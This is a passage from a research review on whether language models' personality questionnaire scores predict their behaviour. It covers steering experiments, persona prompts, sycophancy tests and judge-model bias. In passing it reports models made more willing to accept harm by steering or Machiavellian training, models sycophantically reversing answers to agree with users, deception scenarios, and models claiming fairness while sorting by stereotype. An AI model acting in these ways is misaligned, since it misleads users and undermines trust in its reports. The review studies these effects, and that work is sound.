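Berg and Lulla conclude that features found by contrast change both self-report and behaviour, while features found by label change only self-report. The first two columns fit that conclusion. But features found by label also more than doubled acceptance of harm in the dilemmas, about as much as those found by contrast did.

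Weakening the dark features also made the model accept more harm, when it should have made the model kinder. Perhaps almost any disturbance of this model's activity has that effect. Berg and Lulla could have tested this by steering with random features, but they had no such control. Kocielnik and colleagues did include a similar control, using random directions.

The effect on the vignettes has a reported size of d = 10.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The calculation here is:

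d = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.05² + 0.09²) / 2) = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The effect size, d, is enormous only because it divides a shift of 0.77 points on a five-point scale, from very mild to fairly mild answers, by a tiny standard deviation. This standard deviation measures how much one model's average varied when it answered the same 12 questions five times, with settings that allowed little randomness, whereas in studies of people it measures how much individuals differ. In the persona prompt condition, d is 107. Reducing the randomness further would make d grow without limit, even if the shift stayed the same.

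Steering raised the Short Dark Triad score by 0.75 points. Berg and Lulla report a d of 10.09 for this shift, but comparing it with the spread of human scores gives a more sensible figure. Scores among the people in Kratzke and colleagues' comparison had standard deviations of roughly 0.6 on that test, so the shift equals about 1.3 human standard deviations, which is still a substantial change in self-report.

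Four of the 12 vignette items also account for about three quarters of the total shift: reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage, taking credit for a team's work, letting a useful misunderstanding stand and retaliating for an insult. Berg and Lulla call this a behavioural test, but the model only rated statements from 1 to 5, after being told it was "taking a personality questionnaire", and had no way to carry out the actions described. The vignettes are therefore closer to a second questionnaire than to a record of harmful actions.

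Berg and Lulla also found that steering left deception unchanged, and suggest that safety training may protect models against lying more than against exploiting people. Their main evidence comes from the six deception scenarios that Lulla and colleagues had used. The model's answers were identical in every condition, even with a prompt describing it as deeply Machiavellian and manipulative, so the scenarios probably can't detect much change in deception.

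The two vignettes about deception are somewhat better evidence. Both stayed at the minimum score of 1 under steering, but the persona prompt raised them. The average over all 12 vignettes with that prompt was 4.83, which is possible only if both deception items rose to about 3 or more. Domingues and colleagues' results also suggest that deception is partly separate from other misconduct, though training increased deception in every model in their experiment. Two items in one model are too few to show that dark traits don't reduce honesty.

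### Emotions and preferences

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adjusts emotions, rather than personality traits, in a model's internal activity. Using it changed the models' reasoning, safety and behaviour in multi-step tasks. Strengthening an emotion did not always strengthen its effect, and some emotions made models both more capable and safer.

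Steering with emotions can also break a model's output. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the conditions agreed that steering between joy and anger had changed the tone as intended. Joyful text stayed fluent, but angry text became garbled profanity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked even in a model with 124 million parameters, but it made a multilingual model switch to Chinese. Researchers who count harmful outputs need to distinguish hostile output from broken output.

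Detecting an emotion in a model's activity is weaker evidence than using that activity to change the model's behaviour. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated typical detection tests using only word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers based on which words occur near each other. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in a text, even when the text never named it. A story about a desperate man contains many words that tend to appear near "desperate", so a detector can succeed without finding anything like an emotional state.

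*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that predicted which of two tasks the model would choose, and steering along it changed those choices. The direction also worked when the model played an evil character whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual assistant's. Like Kocielnik and colleagues' most effective directions, it came from the model's choices, not from a description of its personality.

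### Why a cause need not be a predictor

Fine-tuning experiments provide very strong evidence that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior well beyond the training topic. There is much weaker evidence that steering a trait has the same effect.

How well a questionnaire predicts the behaviour of unaltered models depends on more than the causal effect of the trait. Suppose a model's score is its trait level plus a response bias, and its behaviour depends on the trait plus other causes. If the trait, the bias and the other causes are all unrelated, the correlation between score and behaviour across models is:

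r = β · q · σ_S / σ_B

An experiment measures β, the change in behaviour per point of the trait. Here q is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait, and σ_S and σ_B are the standard deviations of scores and behaviour among unaltered models.

Lulla and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of r. Machiavellian training raised the Machiavellianism score by 1.49 points and acceptance of unjustified harm by 31.7 percentage points, so β is about 21.3 percentage points per point of score. The unaltered models had standard deviations of 0.29 points for the score and 8.5 percentage points for harm. If the scores reflected only the trait, q would be 1 and r would be 21.3 × 0.29 / 8.5, or about 0.73, which would make the questionnaire an excellent predictor.

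However, Meyer and colleagues attributed 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, and the Machiavellianism scale has no reverse-scored items to cancel it out. If response bias is as large here, q is between 0.10 and 0.19, and r is only 0.07 to 0.14. These estimates are rough, because there were only seven unaltered models and Meyer's figure comes from the Big Five. Even so, the same causal effect is compatible with a questionnaire that predicts conduct very well and with one that barely predicts it. To find out which, researchers have to measure both scores and conduct in unaltered models.

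Causal results are still useful to developers who plan to change a model's personality. For example, a company that makes its chatbot warmer should check the new version's accuracy with users who are sad or mistaken. Standard tests may miss a drop in accuracy, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly kept their scores on them.

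## Do a model's personality scores predict its behaviour?

Two studies have measured both questionnaire scores and behaviour in unaltered models. The first used human traits and tested whether a model behaves differently in the runs where it scores higher. The second used traits written for chatbots and tested whether high-scoring models behave differently from low-scoring ones. Neither found much of a connection between scores and behaviour, though they leave different possibilities open.

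### From questionnaires to card games

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested six base models, their instruction-tuned versions, and six larger instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep working towards a goal. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three neutral system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its next token).

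The researchers first compared the base models with their tuned versions. The tuned versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, with no clear change in extraversion or conscientiousness. Their scores also varied less between runs on every trait except agreeableness. Han and colleagues put the tuned models about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, but they misread a logistic regression coefficient as the size of the gap between the two groups. The coefficient of 1.48 means that each extra standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that a model is a tuned one by e^1.48, or about 4.4, if the other traits stay the same.

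In the tuned models, self-regulation scores rose with the four desirable traits and fell with neuroticism, much as they do in people. This may reflect a more coherent personality, but the same pattern would appear if all the scores followed one dimension of social desirability, as Zierahn and colleagues' results suggest.

The 12 tuned models then did four kinds of task:

- **Risk-taking.** The model faces 32 cards and says how many it will turn over. Good cards add points, and the first bad card takes points away and ends the game. Since the prompt tells the model to maximise its points, there is a best answer, and a model that calculates it will give the same number however cautious it is.
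- **Implicit association.** The model sees words such as "peace" and "violence" and assigns each to one of two groups, such as Black and White. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. People take this test against the clock, because their reaction times are what reveal an association. The text version records only the choices.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One score compares the first rating with the model's accuracy, and another compares the two ratings. The model has no reason to lie here, so the task measures overconfidence and consistency more than honesty in the everyday sense.
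- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma with a user who favours the opposite answer. The score is the share of answers it reverses.

From research on people, Han and colleagues worked out which way each link should run. Extraverts should take more risks, for example, and agreeable respondents should be more sycophantic. They then tested within each model whether its trait scores predicted its task scores across runs:

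| Trait | Links that were significant | Share of those in the human direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 32% | 42% |
| Conscientiousness | 27% | 50% |
| Extraversion | 20% | 55% |
| Agreeableness | 27% | 75% |
| Neuroticism | 18% | 30% |
| Self-regulation | 20% | 58% |

Overall, about 24% of the links were significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction seen in people. These percentages imply roughly 84 significant links out of 350, with 44 in the human direction, which is close to the half expected by chance. Even the 75% for agreeableness is only 12 links out of 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

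The direction of the link between agreeableness and sycophancy also differed between models. Sycophancy rose with agreeableness in the six large models and fell with it in the six small ones, and both results were significant. A developer could still use the score if the link ran opposite to the human one, as long as it did so in every model. Since the direction varies, anyone using the score would first have to find out which way it works in a particular model, which means measuring the behaviour anyway.

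The 24% is more surprising than the 52%, because only about 5% of the links, or 18 out of 350, should be significant by chance if scores and behaviour were unrelated. Each model may have real links of its own, but it is more likely that many of the tests overstated the significance of their results, since each relied on 27 runs that shared three prompts and three temperatures. In the same group's follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, only three of 88 links between Big Five scores and behaviour were significant, about as many as expected by chance.

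Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 82% went in the same direction as in humans for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above 50%, and among 12 models, chance alone would produce one such result about a quarter of the time. The study is too small to show whether the improvement with size is real, and it included no reasoning models.

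### One respondent, 27 times

The design has a more basic problem. It is like giving one person the same questionnaire on 27 days and checking whether they take more risks on the days when their extraversion score is slightly higher. That test could easily find no link even if extraverts generally take more risks, because one person's score hardly changes.

Han and colleagues' runs of a model differed only in random sampling and a few neutral words in the prompt. They gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations and matched these by their settings, so random variation in the questionnaire answers couldn't predict random variation in the task results.

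A standard formula gives the cost of having so little variation. Suppose that a trait has a correlation of r with behaviour in a varied population, and that the standard deviation of the trait in the sample is only a fraction u of its value in that population. The correlation in the sample is then:

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

The usual correlation between a human trait and a single act is 0.20. If r is 0.20 and u is 0.3, r′ is only about 0.06, and researchers would need more than 2,000 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 27 runs, they would have that chance only if the correlation were about 0.52 or larger.

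Han and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models for this test because their profiles were more stable than those of base models. This stability made it harder to predict differences in behaviour between runs, because the scores varied less.

Their results therefore count against the claim that small run-to-run changes in a model's score predict what it will do in a separate conversation. They provide little evidence about whether models that score high behave differently from models that score low, which a company choosing between models would want to know. Twelve models are too few to answer that, because the study could reliably detect only correlations between models of about 0.73 or stronger.

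When the follow-up study had its models answer as 30 different personas, their self-reports varied more, but this didn't create a link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lacked one.

### Why a persona can change the tone but not the answer

Han and colleagues also used personas. In three styles of prompt, they told models to be "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" or used similar lists of adjectives. They then tested how well a model's questionnaire scores, or its sycophancy, predicted whether it had been given the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had been given the persona by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (0.03, p = 0.67).

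The second figure depends on the wording. Across the three styles, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one of the results was highly significant. A coefficient of 0.32 is a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is small but not negligible.

A second persona, "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", raised self-reported self-regulation, and conscientiousness even more, but had no reliable effect on how many cards the models turned over. The 2026 conference version of *The Personality Illusion* says personality prompts have a "much weaker effect" on models' behaviour than on their self-reports.

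This seems to conflict with the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a disagreeable persona made models write far more toxic text. But toxicity depends on wording, which a persona changes. In the sycophancy test, the model could only answer "yes" or "no", so it could not express a warmer or colder tone.

The personas also differed in how directly they described the behaviour. Wang's disagreeable character angers easily and holds grudges, which is close to describing someone who writes toxic comments. "Agreeable, supportive, compassionate" gives a model much less guidance on whether to change its mind about a moral dilemma, since a compassionate character might well refuse to give in when the user's answer would hurt somebody.

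The result also depends on what a persona is compared with. Wang's biggest differences were between opposite personas, whereas Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with an assistant that was probably quite agreeable already. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) show in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* how much difference this can make. They gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each persona answered 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and looked for agreement. A program searched each reply for key phrases and scored the reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

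In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest correlation, but its average sycophancy score was 0.36 with no persona and only 0.05 with one. A researcher who compared its personas with the plain assistant would conclude that personas make it less sycophantic, and could miss the strong link with agreeableness. Han and colleagues could make only that comparison, because they had no disagreeable persona.

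The correlations in Shah and colleagues' study make the differences in behaviour look larger than they were. Llama's behaviour scores had a standard deviation of just 0.08 across personas, so even with a correlation of 0.87, a one-standard-deviation increase in agreeableness went with a rise of about 0.07 in that score. The correlation was negative (−0.48) for GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, and the smallest model agreed with everything.

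The models also rated each persona's agreeableness themselves, so the ratings and the replies were both based on the same persona description. Neither is evidence about a model without a persona.

### Traits written for chatbots

Perhaps agreeableness and neuroticism are simply the wrong traits for chatbots. Contreras tested this with the questionnaire about chatbot behaviour. The five traits that emerged from the answers of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, were:

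- responsiveness: adapting to the user's needs
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: treating ambiguous requests with suspicion or refusing them
- boldness: being original and opinionated
- verbosity: adding background, disclaimers and offers to continue

This study compared models with each other, so random differences between runs mattered much less. Each model's score was an average over 30 runs, and on most traits the averages differed widely. Responsiveness, for example, ranged from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the five-point scale. The exception was deference, on which every model scored below 2.

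Contreras measured behaviour with 20 everyday requests, four for each trait, that gave models a chance to show the trait without requiring it. For example, a model asked for restaurant tips could be opinionated. Each model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on all five traits, except those from their own developers' models. 151 people also rated 300 of these replies, using the same statements, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

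The table shows the correlations across the 25 models, with 95% confidence intervals for the comparison between self-reports and human ratings:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 | 0.63 |
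| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, so their ratings contain information about real differences. The models' descriptions of themselves were hardly related to either set of ratings.

Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this. The usual correction divides a correlation by the highest value that the reliabilities of the two measures, r_xx and r_yy, would allow:

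corrected r = r / √(r_xx · r_yy)

The self-reports were almost perfectly reliable, while the reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. After correction for unreliability, the correlations are 0.26 for responsiveness, 0.14 for boldness and −0.18 for both deference and guardedness. Only the correlation for verbosity rises a lot, to 0.71.

The guardedness result is the most useful one for safety. People's ratings were more reliable for this trait than for any other, so people could evidently tell which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions didn't help identify them. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was two standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above average. An earlier version of the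 paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.

### The exception for verbosity

Models that described themselves as wordy did seem to people to add more than the user had asked for. The correlation was 0.40, about 71% of the highest value possible with ratings this noisy. When Contreras looked at each request separately, verbosity was also the only trait with a reliably positive correlation, although it was positive for only 13 of the 20 requests.

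However, self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. It correlated slightly more strongly with offers such as "would you like me to" (0.35), so these self-reports may reflect a habit of adding extras more than length. The confidence interval for the main correlation also includes zero. The verbosity trait depends heavily on OpenAI's four models, since the factor analysis found a noticeably different fifth factor without them.

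Verbosity is easy to observe, and people's self-descriptions also tend to match others' impressions best for visible traits with little moral weight. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to describe themselves as careful whether or not they are, but have less effect on how they describe their verbosity. This would explain why guardedness scores predicted behaviour so poorly, but nobody has tested it.

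### When models judge models

Self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, or 0.26 after correcting for noise. A researcher who had used only model judges would have taken the 0.53 as good evidence that the scale works.

One possible explanation is that the judges and the self-reports share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which people don't share. If a single quality were behind all three measures, their correlations would have to fit together. Let a, b and c be the correlations of that quality with the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings, all of them positive. The three observed correlations would then be ab (self-reports and judges), bc (judges and people) and ac (self-reports and people). Because b² can't exceed 1:

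ac ≥ ab · bc

The right-hand side is 0.53 × 0.59, so the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least about 0.31. The observed correlation is well below that, at 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. A test of the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 gave p = 0.042, which wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the five traits tested.

The usual safeguards would not remove a shared preference of this kind. Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they all have, and adjusting for the length and formatting of the replies left the link between self-reports and judges' ratings intact. Contreras found firmer evidence of a simpler bias. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, so the judges seem to have barely distinguished length from unrequested material.

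Many of the persona and fine-tuning studies also used language models as judges. This is less of a concern when the judge only decides whether an agent leaked a patient's records, especially if researchers have checked its decisions against human judgments. It is a bigger concern when the judge rates something as vague as helpfulness and researchers use those ratings to validate another model's self-reports.

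### How much can 25 models show?

The confidence intervals for single traits are wide. The interval for boldness's correlation with human ratings runs from −0.33 to 0.47, and Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. Models from one developer also share data and training methods, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated ones would. But no single developer was responsible for the overall pattern, since leaving out each one in turn never changed the sign of a correlation of 0.20 or more.

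The average correlation over the five traits is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18. The human figure of 0.20 is for single acts, whereas here people rated about 12 replies per model. If the replies correlated 0.10 with each other, averaging 12 of them would raise a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.48. Contreras's study therefore makes it unlikely that, on average over the five traits, these self-descriptions predict behaviour as well as a typical human trait would. For guardedness alone, a correlation that is more than weakly positive is unlikely, but moderately useful correlations are still possible for boldness, responsiveness and verbosity.

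One reason for caution is that only four of the 20 requests were aimed at any given trait, and a guarded model has little chance to show guardedness when a user asks for a restaurant tip. On the four requests aimed at guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose to 0.35, but on the four aimed at responsiveness it fell to −0.42. Across all five traits, the correlation on the requests aimed at each trait averaged 0.01. These figures rest on six to nine human ratings per model and trait, too few to tell whether better-chosen situations would reveal a link.

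The format of the questions may also be part of the problem. In Contreras's questionnaire, models rated 240 general statements about themselves and chose what they would do in 60 scenarios with four options each. The two kinds of item covered the same tendencies, but their scores had an average correlation of −0.07 across models. A model's ratings of itself therefore didn't predict what it said it would do, even within the same questionnaire.

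## Do questions about one specific behaviour predict it better?

Questions about broad tendencies have predicted little so far, even those Contreras wrote for chatbots. In people, questions about one particular act predict behaviour much better. Armitage and Conner's review found a correlation of 0.47 between intention and behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tests whether this also holds for language models, and so whether Han and colleagues' questions predicted so little because they were about broad tendencies.

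### Two questionnaires and four tasks

The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, on the same kinds of task that Han and colleagues used: turning over cards, keeping or changing an answer when a user disagrees, rating confidence in factual answers, and sorting words into social groups. None of these models is current.

Each model answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which has items such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and a 13-item questionnaire about following a named strategy in the task. Answers to the second questionnaire were on a scale from 1 to 7. One item for the card game was "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently in the Columbia Card Task". Other items covered whether the strategy was a good idea, whether the model felt pressure to follow it and whether it was able to.

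Every task had two strategies, and the models answered the specific questions about each strategy in separate runs. For the card game, the strategies were loss-averse play and gain-seeking play. For sycophancy, they were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. For implicit bias, they were unbiased sorting and fast, intuitive sorting, and for honesty, they were matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable.

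The behaviour score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the model's conduct fitted the strategy it had been asked about. A model that turned over few cards therefore scored high after questions about loss-averse play and low after questions about gain-seeking play. With 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, each model had 54 pairs of ratings and behaviour per task. The researchers calculated the correlation within each model, then averaged over models:

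| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

In a single conversation, answers to specific questions had a mean correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which the researchers regard as under deliberate control. This mean includes weaker scales than those in the table, which shows only the strongest for each task. For example, the researchers expected questions about social pressure to matter most for sycophancy, but these had a correlation of only 0.19 with behaviour.

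The correlations also varied widely between models. The average over all four tasks ranged from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the three deliberate tasks, 33 of the individual correlations were significantly positive and nine were significantly negative.

### What the correlations measure

The comparison gives the specific questions an advantage. Big Five items don't mention a strategy, so a model's runs differed only in random sampling and a few words of the system prompt, the same narrow range that limited Han and colleagues' study. Runs of the specific questionnaire also differed in a much larger way, because half asked about one strategy and half about another. The researchers acknowledge this asymmetry and consider it part of what makes specific questions useful.

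On every task except the card game, a model's runs form two clusters, one for each strategy, with no smooth trend within either. The correlation therefore mostly shows whether the model gave higher ratings to the strategy that its behaviour fitted better, which is closer to one observation per model than to 54. This also makes the comparison with the human figure of 0.47 doubtful, because that figure comes from different people answering questions about the same act.

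As a check, the researchers correlated the difference between a model's ratings of the two strategies with the difference in its behaviour. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for risk-taking but fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy. The check doesn't work for honesty, because its two strategies aren't opposites. So although the card game looks weakest among the deliberate tasks in the table, it provides the best evidence that stronger intentions go with different behaviour, at least within one conversation.

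### A question that works like an instruction

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* distinguishes two reasons why a model's answers might match its behaviour. One is that training may have produced a tendency that affects both. The other is priming, in which a questionnaire that is still in the conversation can influence what the model does next, even if nobody tells it to be consistent.

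Average behaviour after different questionnaires shows how strong priming can be:

| Earlier in the conversation | Dilemmas in which the model gave in to the user | Cards turned over (out of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions about independent judgement or loss-averse play | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring or gain-seeking play | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |

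Questions about independent judgement eliminated sycophancy, so they worked much like an instruction to think independently. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention dilemmas or card games, changed behaviour on both tasks. Any long text before the task might have done the same, because the study didn't test an unrelated text in place of the questionnaire.

Priming explains why the correlation for sycophancy disappeared in separate conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly similar across the two settings, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 mostly resisted the user when they could see the questions about independence and mostly gave in when they couldn't.

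To estimate how much priming mattered, the researchers measured how far ratings and behaviour moved when they switched from one strategy to the other. They then divided the shift in ratings by the shift in behaviour, both in standard deviations. The ratio was 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for risk-taking, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. A low ratio means that the wording affected behaviour more than ratings, which suggests priming. Ranking the four tasks by the size of their correlations in separate conversations gives the same order, as the explanation predicts. But with only four tasks, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24.

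### How much is left in separate conversations?

Priming can't produce a correlation in a new conversation, because the model has no access to its earlier answers. A shared cause still can, and this is most likely for honesty, where the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.53 in a new conversation.

Most models did not have a correlation anywhere near 0.53, however. It was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but at most 0.15 for seven of the others. The method of averaging gives extra weight to such extreme values. It first converts each correlation with Fisher's formula:

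z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A correlation of 0.15 stays at 0.15 when converted to a z value, but 0.97 becomes 2.09. The researchers average the z values and convert the average back to a correlation, so a few nearly perfect correlations can raise the mean considerably.

Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.65, down from 0.75 in a single conversation, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.66, up from 0.38. Qwen3 235B had the second-highest correlation in a single conversation, at 0.72, but fell to −0.14 in separate ones. A model's correlation in a single conversation was therefore a poor predictor of its correlation in separate conversations.

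Kocielnik and colleagues used steering experiments to look for a shared cause of self-reported and actual risk-taking inside four small models. The directions that changed self-reports were almost at right angles to those that changed behaviour, and removing what they had in common left the directions with between 92% and 102% of their effect. We would expect this if self-reported and actual risk-taking had little in common inside the models. It also fits the weak correlation of 0.12 between them in separate conversations. Neither the steering result nor the correlation rules out a shared cause for self-reported and actual honesty.

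### Steadier answers from personas

The researchers also tried to give models a more stable identity. They replaced the variations in sampling settings with 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

Self-reports became more consistent between the two settings. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for models' intentions and from 0.01 to 0.61 for the Big Five trait of openness. But self-reports did not start to correlate with behaviour in any model where they hadn't before, and in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B that correlation fell to 0.40 and 0.50.

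These personas contain almost nothing about taking risks or giving in to other people, so they aren't a strong test of whether personas can connect self-reports with behaviour. Shah and colleagues' personas, which ranged from confrontational to accommodating, did affect how often most models agreed with users. Still, when a company gives its chatbot a colourful biography, more consistent questionnaire answers don't show that the chatbot's behaviour is more predictable.

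### Fair intentions and stereotyped answers

The correlation for implicit bias was strongly negative. According to the researchers, models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias gave more stereotyped answers. They compare the models to people who try to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it, and they count the result as support for the theory of planned behaviour. Eight of the 41 significant correlations they list as consistent with the theory are negative correlations from this task.

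Counting these as successes is hard to justify. The theory concerns deliberate acts, and the researchers included implicit bias partly as a control, a task where specific questions shouldn't predict behaviour and the correlation should therefore be near zero. In people, stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation of about 0.15 to 0.25, and only occasionally a negative one. If a correlation near zero and a strongly negative one both support the theory, this task can hardly provide evidence against it.

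The scoring can also produce a negative correlation when intentions have no effect at all. Imagine a model that gives equally stereotyped answers in every run, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and says it would rather sort without bias:

| Strategy in the questions | Stated intention (1 to 7) | Stereotyping | Fit with the strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased sorting | 6.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fast, intuitive sorting | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

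The higher intention always goes with the poorer fit, so the correlation is −1, even though the model never changed its behaviour.

Real runs also contain random variation. Let d_x be the gap between the average ratings of the two strategies and d_y the gap between the average fit scores, both in standard deviations. If ratings and fit are unrelated among runs about the same strategy, the correlation over all runs is:

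r = −[d_x / √(d_x² + 4)] · [d_y / √(d_y² + 4)]

For questions about the models' attitude to the strategies, the average d_x was 2.98. If behaviour hardly varies, d_y is large and the second factor is close to 1, so the expected correlation is about −0.83. The observed correlation for these questions was −0.74. The comparison is rough because d_x is an average over quite different models, but it suggests that the scoring could account for the whole effect.

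The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Most of them gave highly stereotyped answers in both settings, whichever strategy the questions were about. When the researchers compared differences in ratings with differences in raw bias scores, the correlation changed from negative to weakly positive, at 0.16.

There is still a constant gap between the models' words and behaviour. They endorsed fair sorting and then sorted by stereotype. This gap matters to anyone who checks for bias with a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that a model with stronger intentions to be fair is more biased than one with weaker intentions.

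### Closer to real use

Testing in separate conversations is more realistic, because a company might give a model a questionnaire before release, but a customer's conversation normally starts without those answers. An auditor who asked about independent judgement and then tested the model in the same conversation would have found no sycophancy, but in a new conversation the model gave in 55% of the time. The company could preserve the effect by keeping the questionnaire in the system prompt, but a plain instruction to judge independently would probably work as well.

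Companies also need to compare models, but the study offers little help. In the same-conversation runs, models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks on average, as one would expect from people. But models with higher openness scores gave more stereotyped answers, the opposite of what the researchers expected. These were the only two significant results among eight Big Five comparisons between the 11 models.

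Other studies have asked questions that match the behaviour more closely. In *Strangers to Themselves*, showing models the exact test items raised the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour from 0.04 to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28).

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, built the behavioural test from the questionnaire. They reworded its statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe tendencies in giving advice, then turned each statement into realistic dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Human reviewers confirmed that each dilemma matched its statement. The researchers then compared 25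 models' agreement with the statements to the advice they gave. They used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because an obviously right answer could hide a model's own tendency.

All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results are hard to compare, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of impulsive advice, and that share also depends on how tempting the dilemmas make the impulsive option. The models' rankings are better evidence of whether self-reports predict advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model's rank on a trait's self-report scale often failed to predict its rank in the advice it gave, even though the dilemmas were based on the scale's own statements.

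## Do prejudice scores and stated values predict biased decisions?

For many companies, whether a model treats people equally matters more than whether it is impulsive. A low score on a prejudice questionnaire would be reassuring if it meant that the model recommended equally good neighbourhoods to Black and white renters. Models also state preferences, for example between charities, which could influence the advice they give. Researchers have compared both measures with models' decisions, and stated preferences have predicted those decisions much better than prejudice scores have.

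### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave three questionnaires to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The sexism test has 22 items, some hostile ("Women are too easily offended") and some patronising ("Women should be cherished and protected by men"). The racism test has eight items about whether Black people demand too much or try too little. The morality test has 30 items on care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity.

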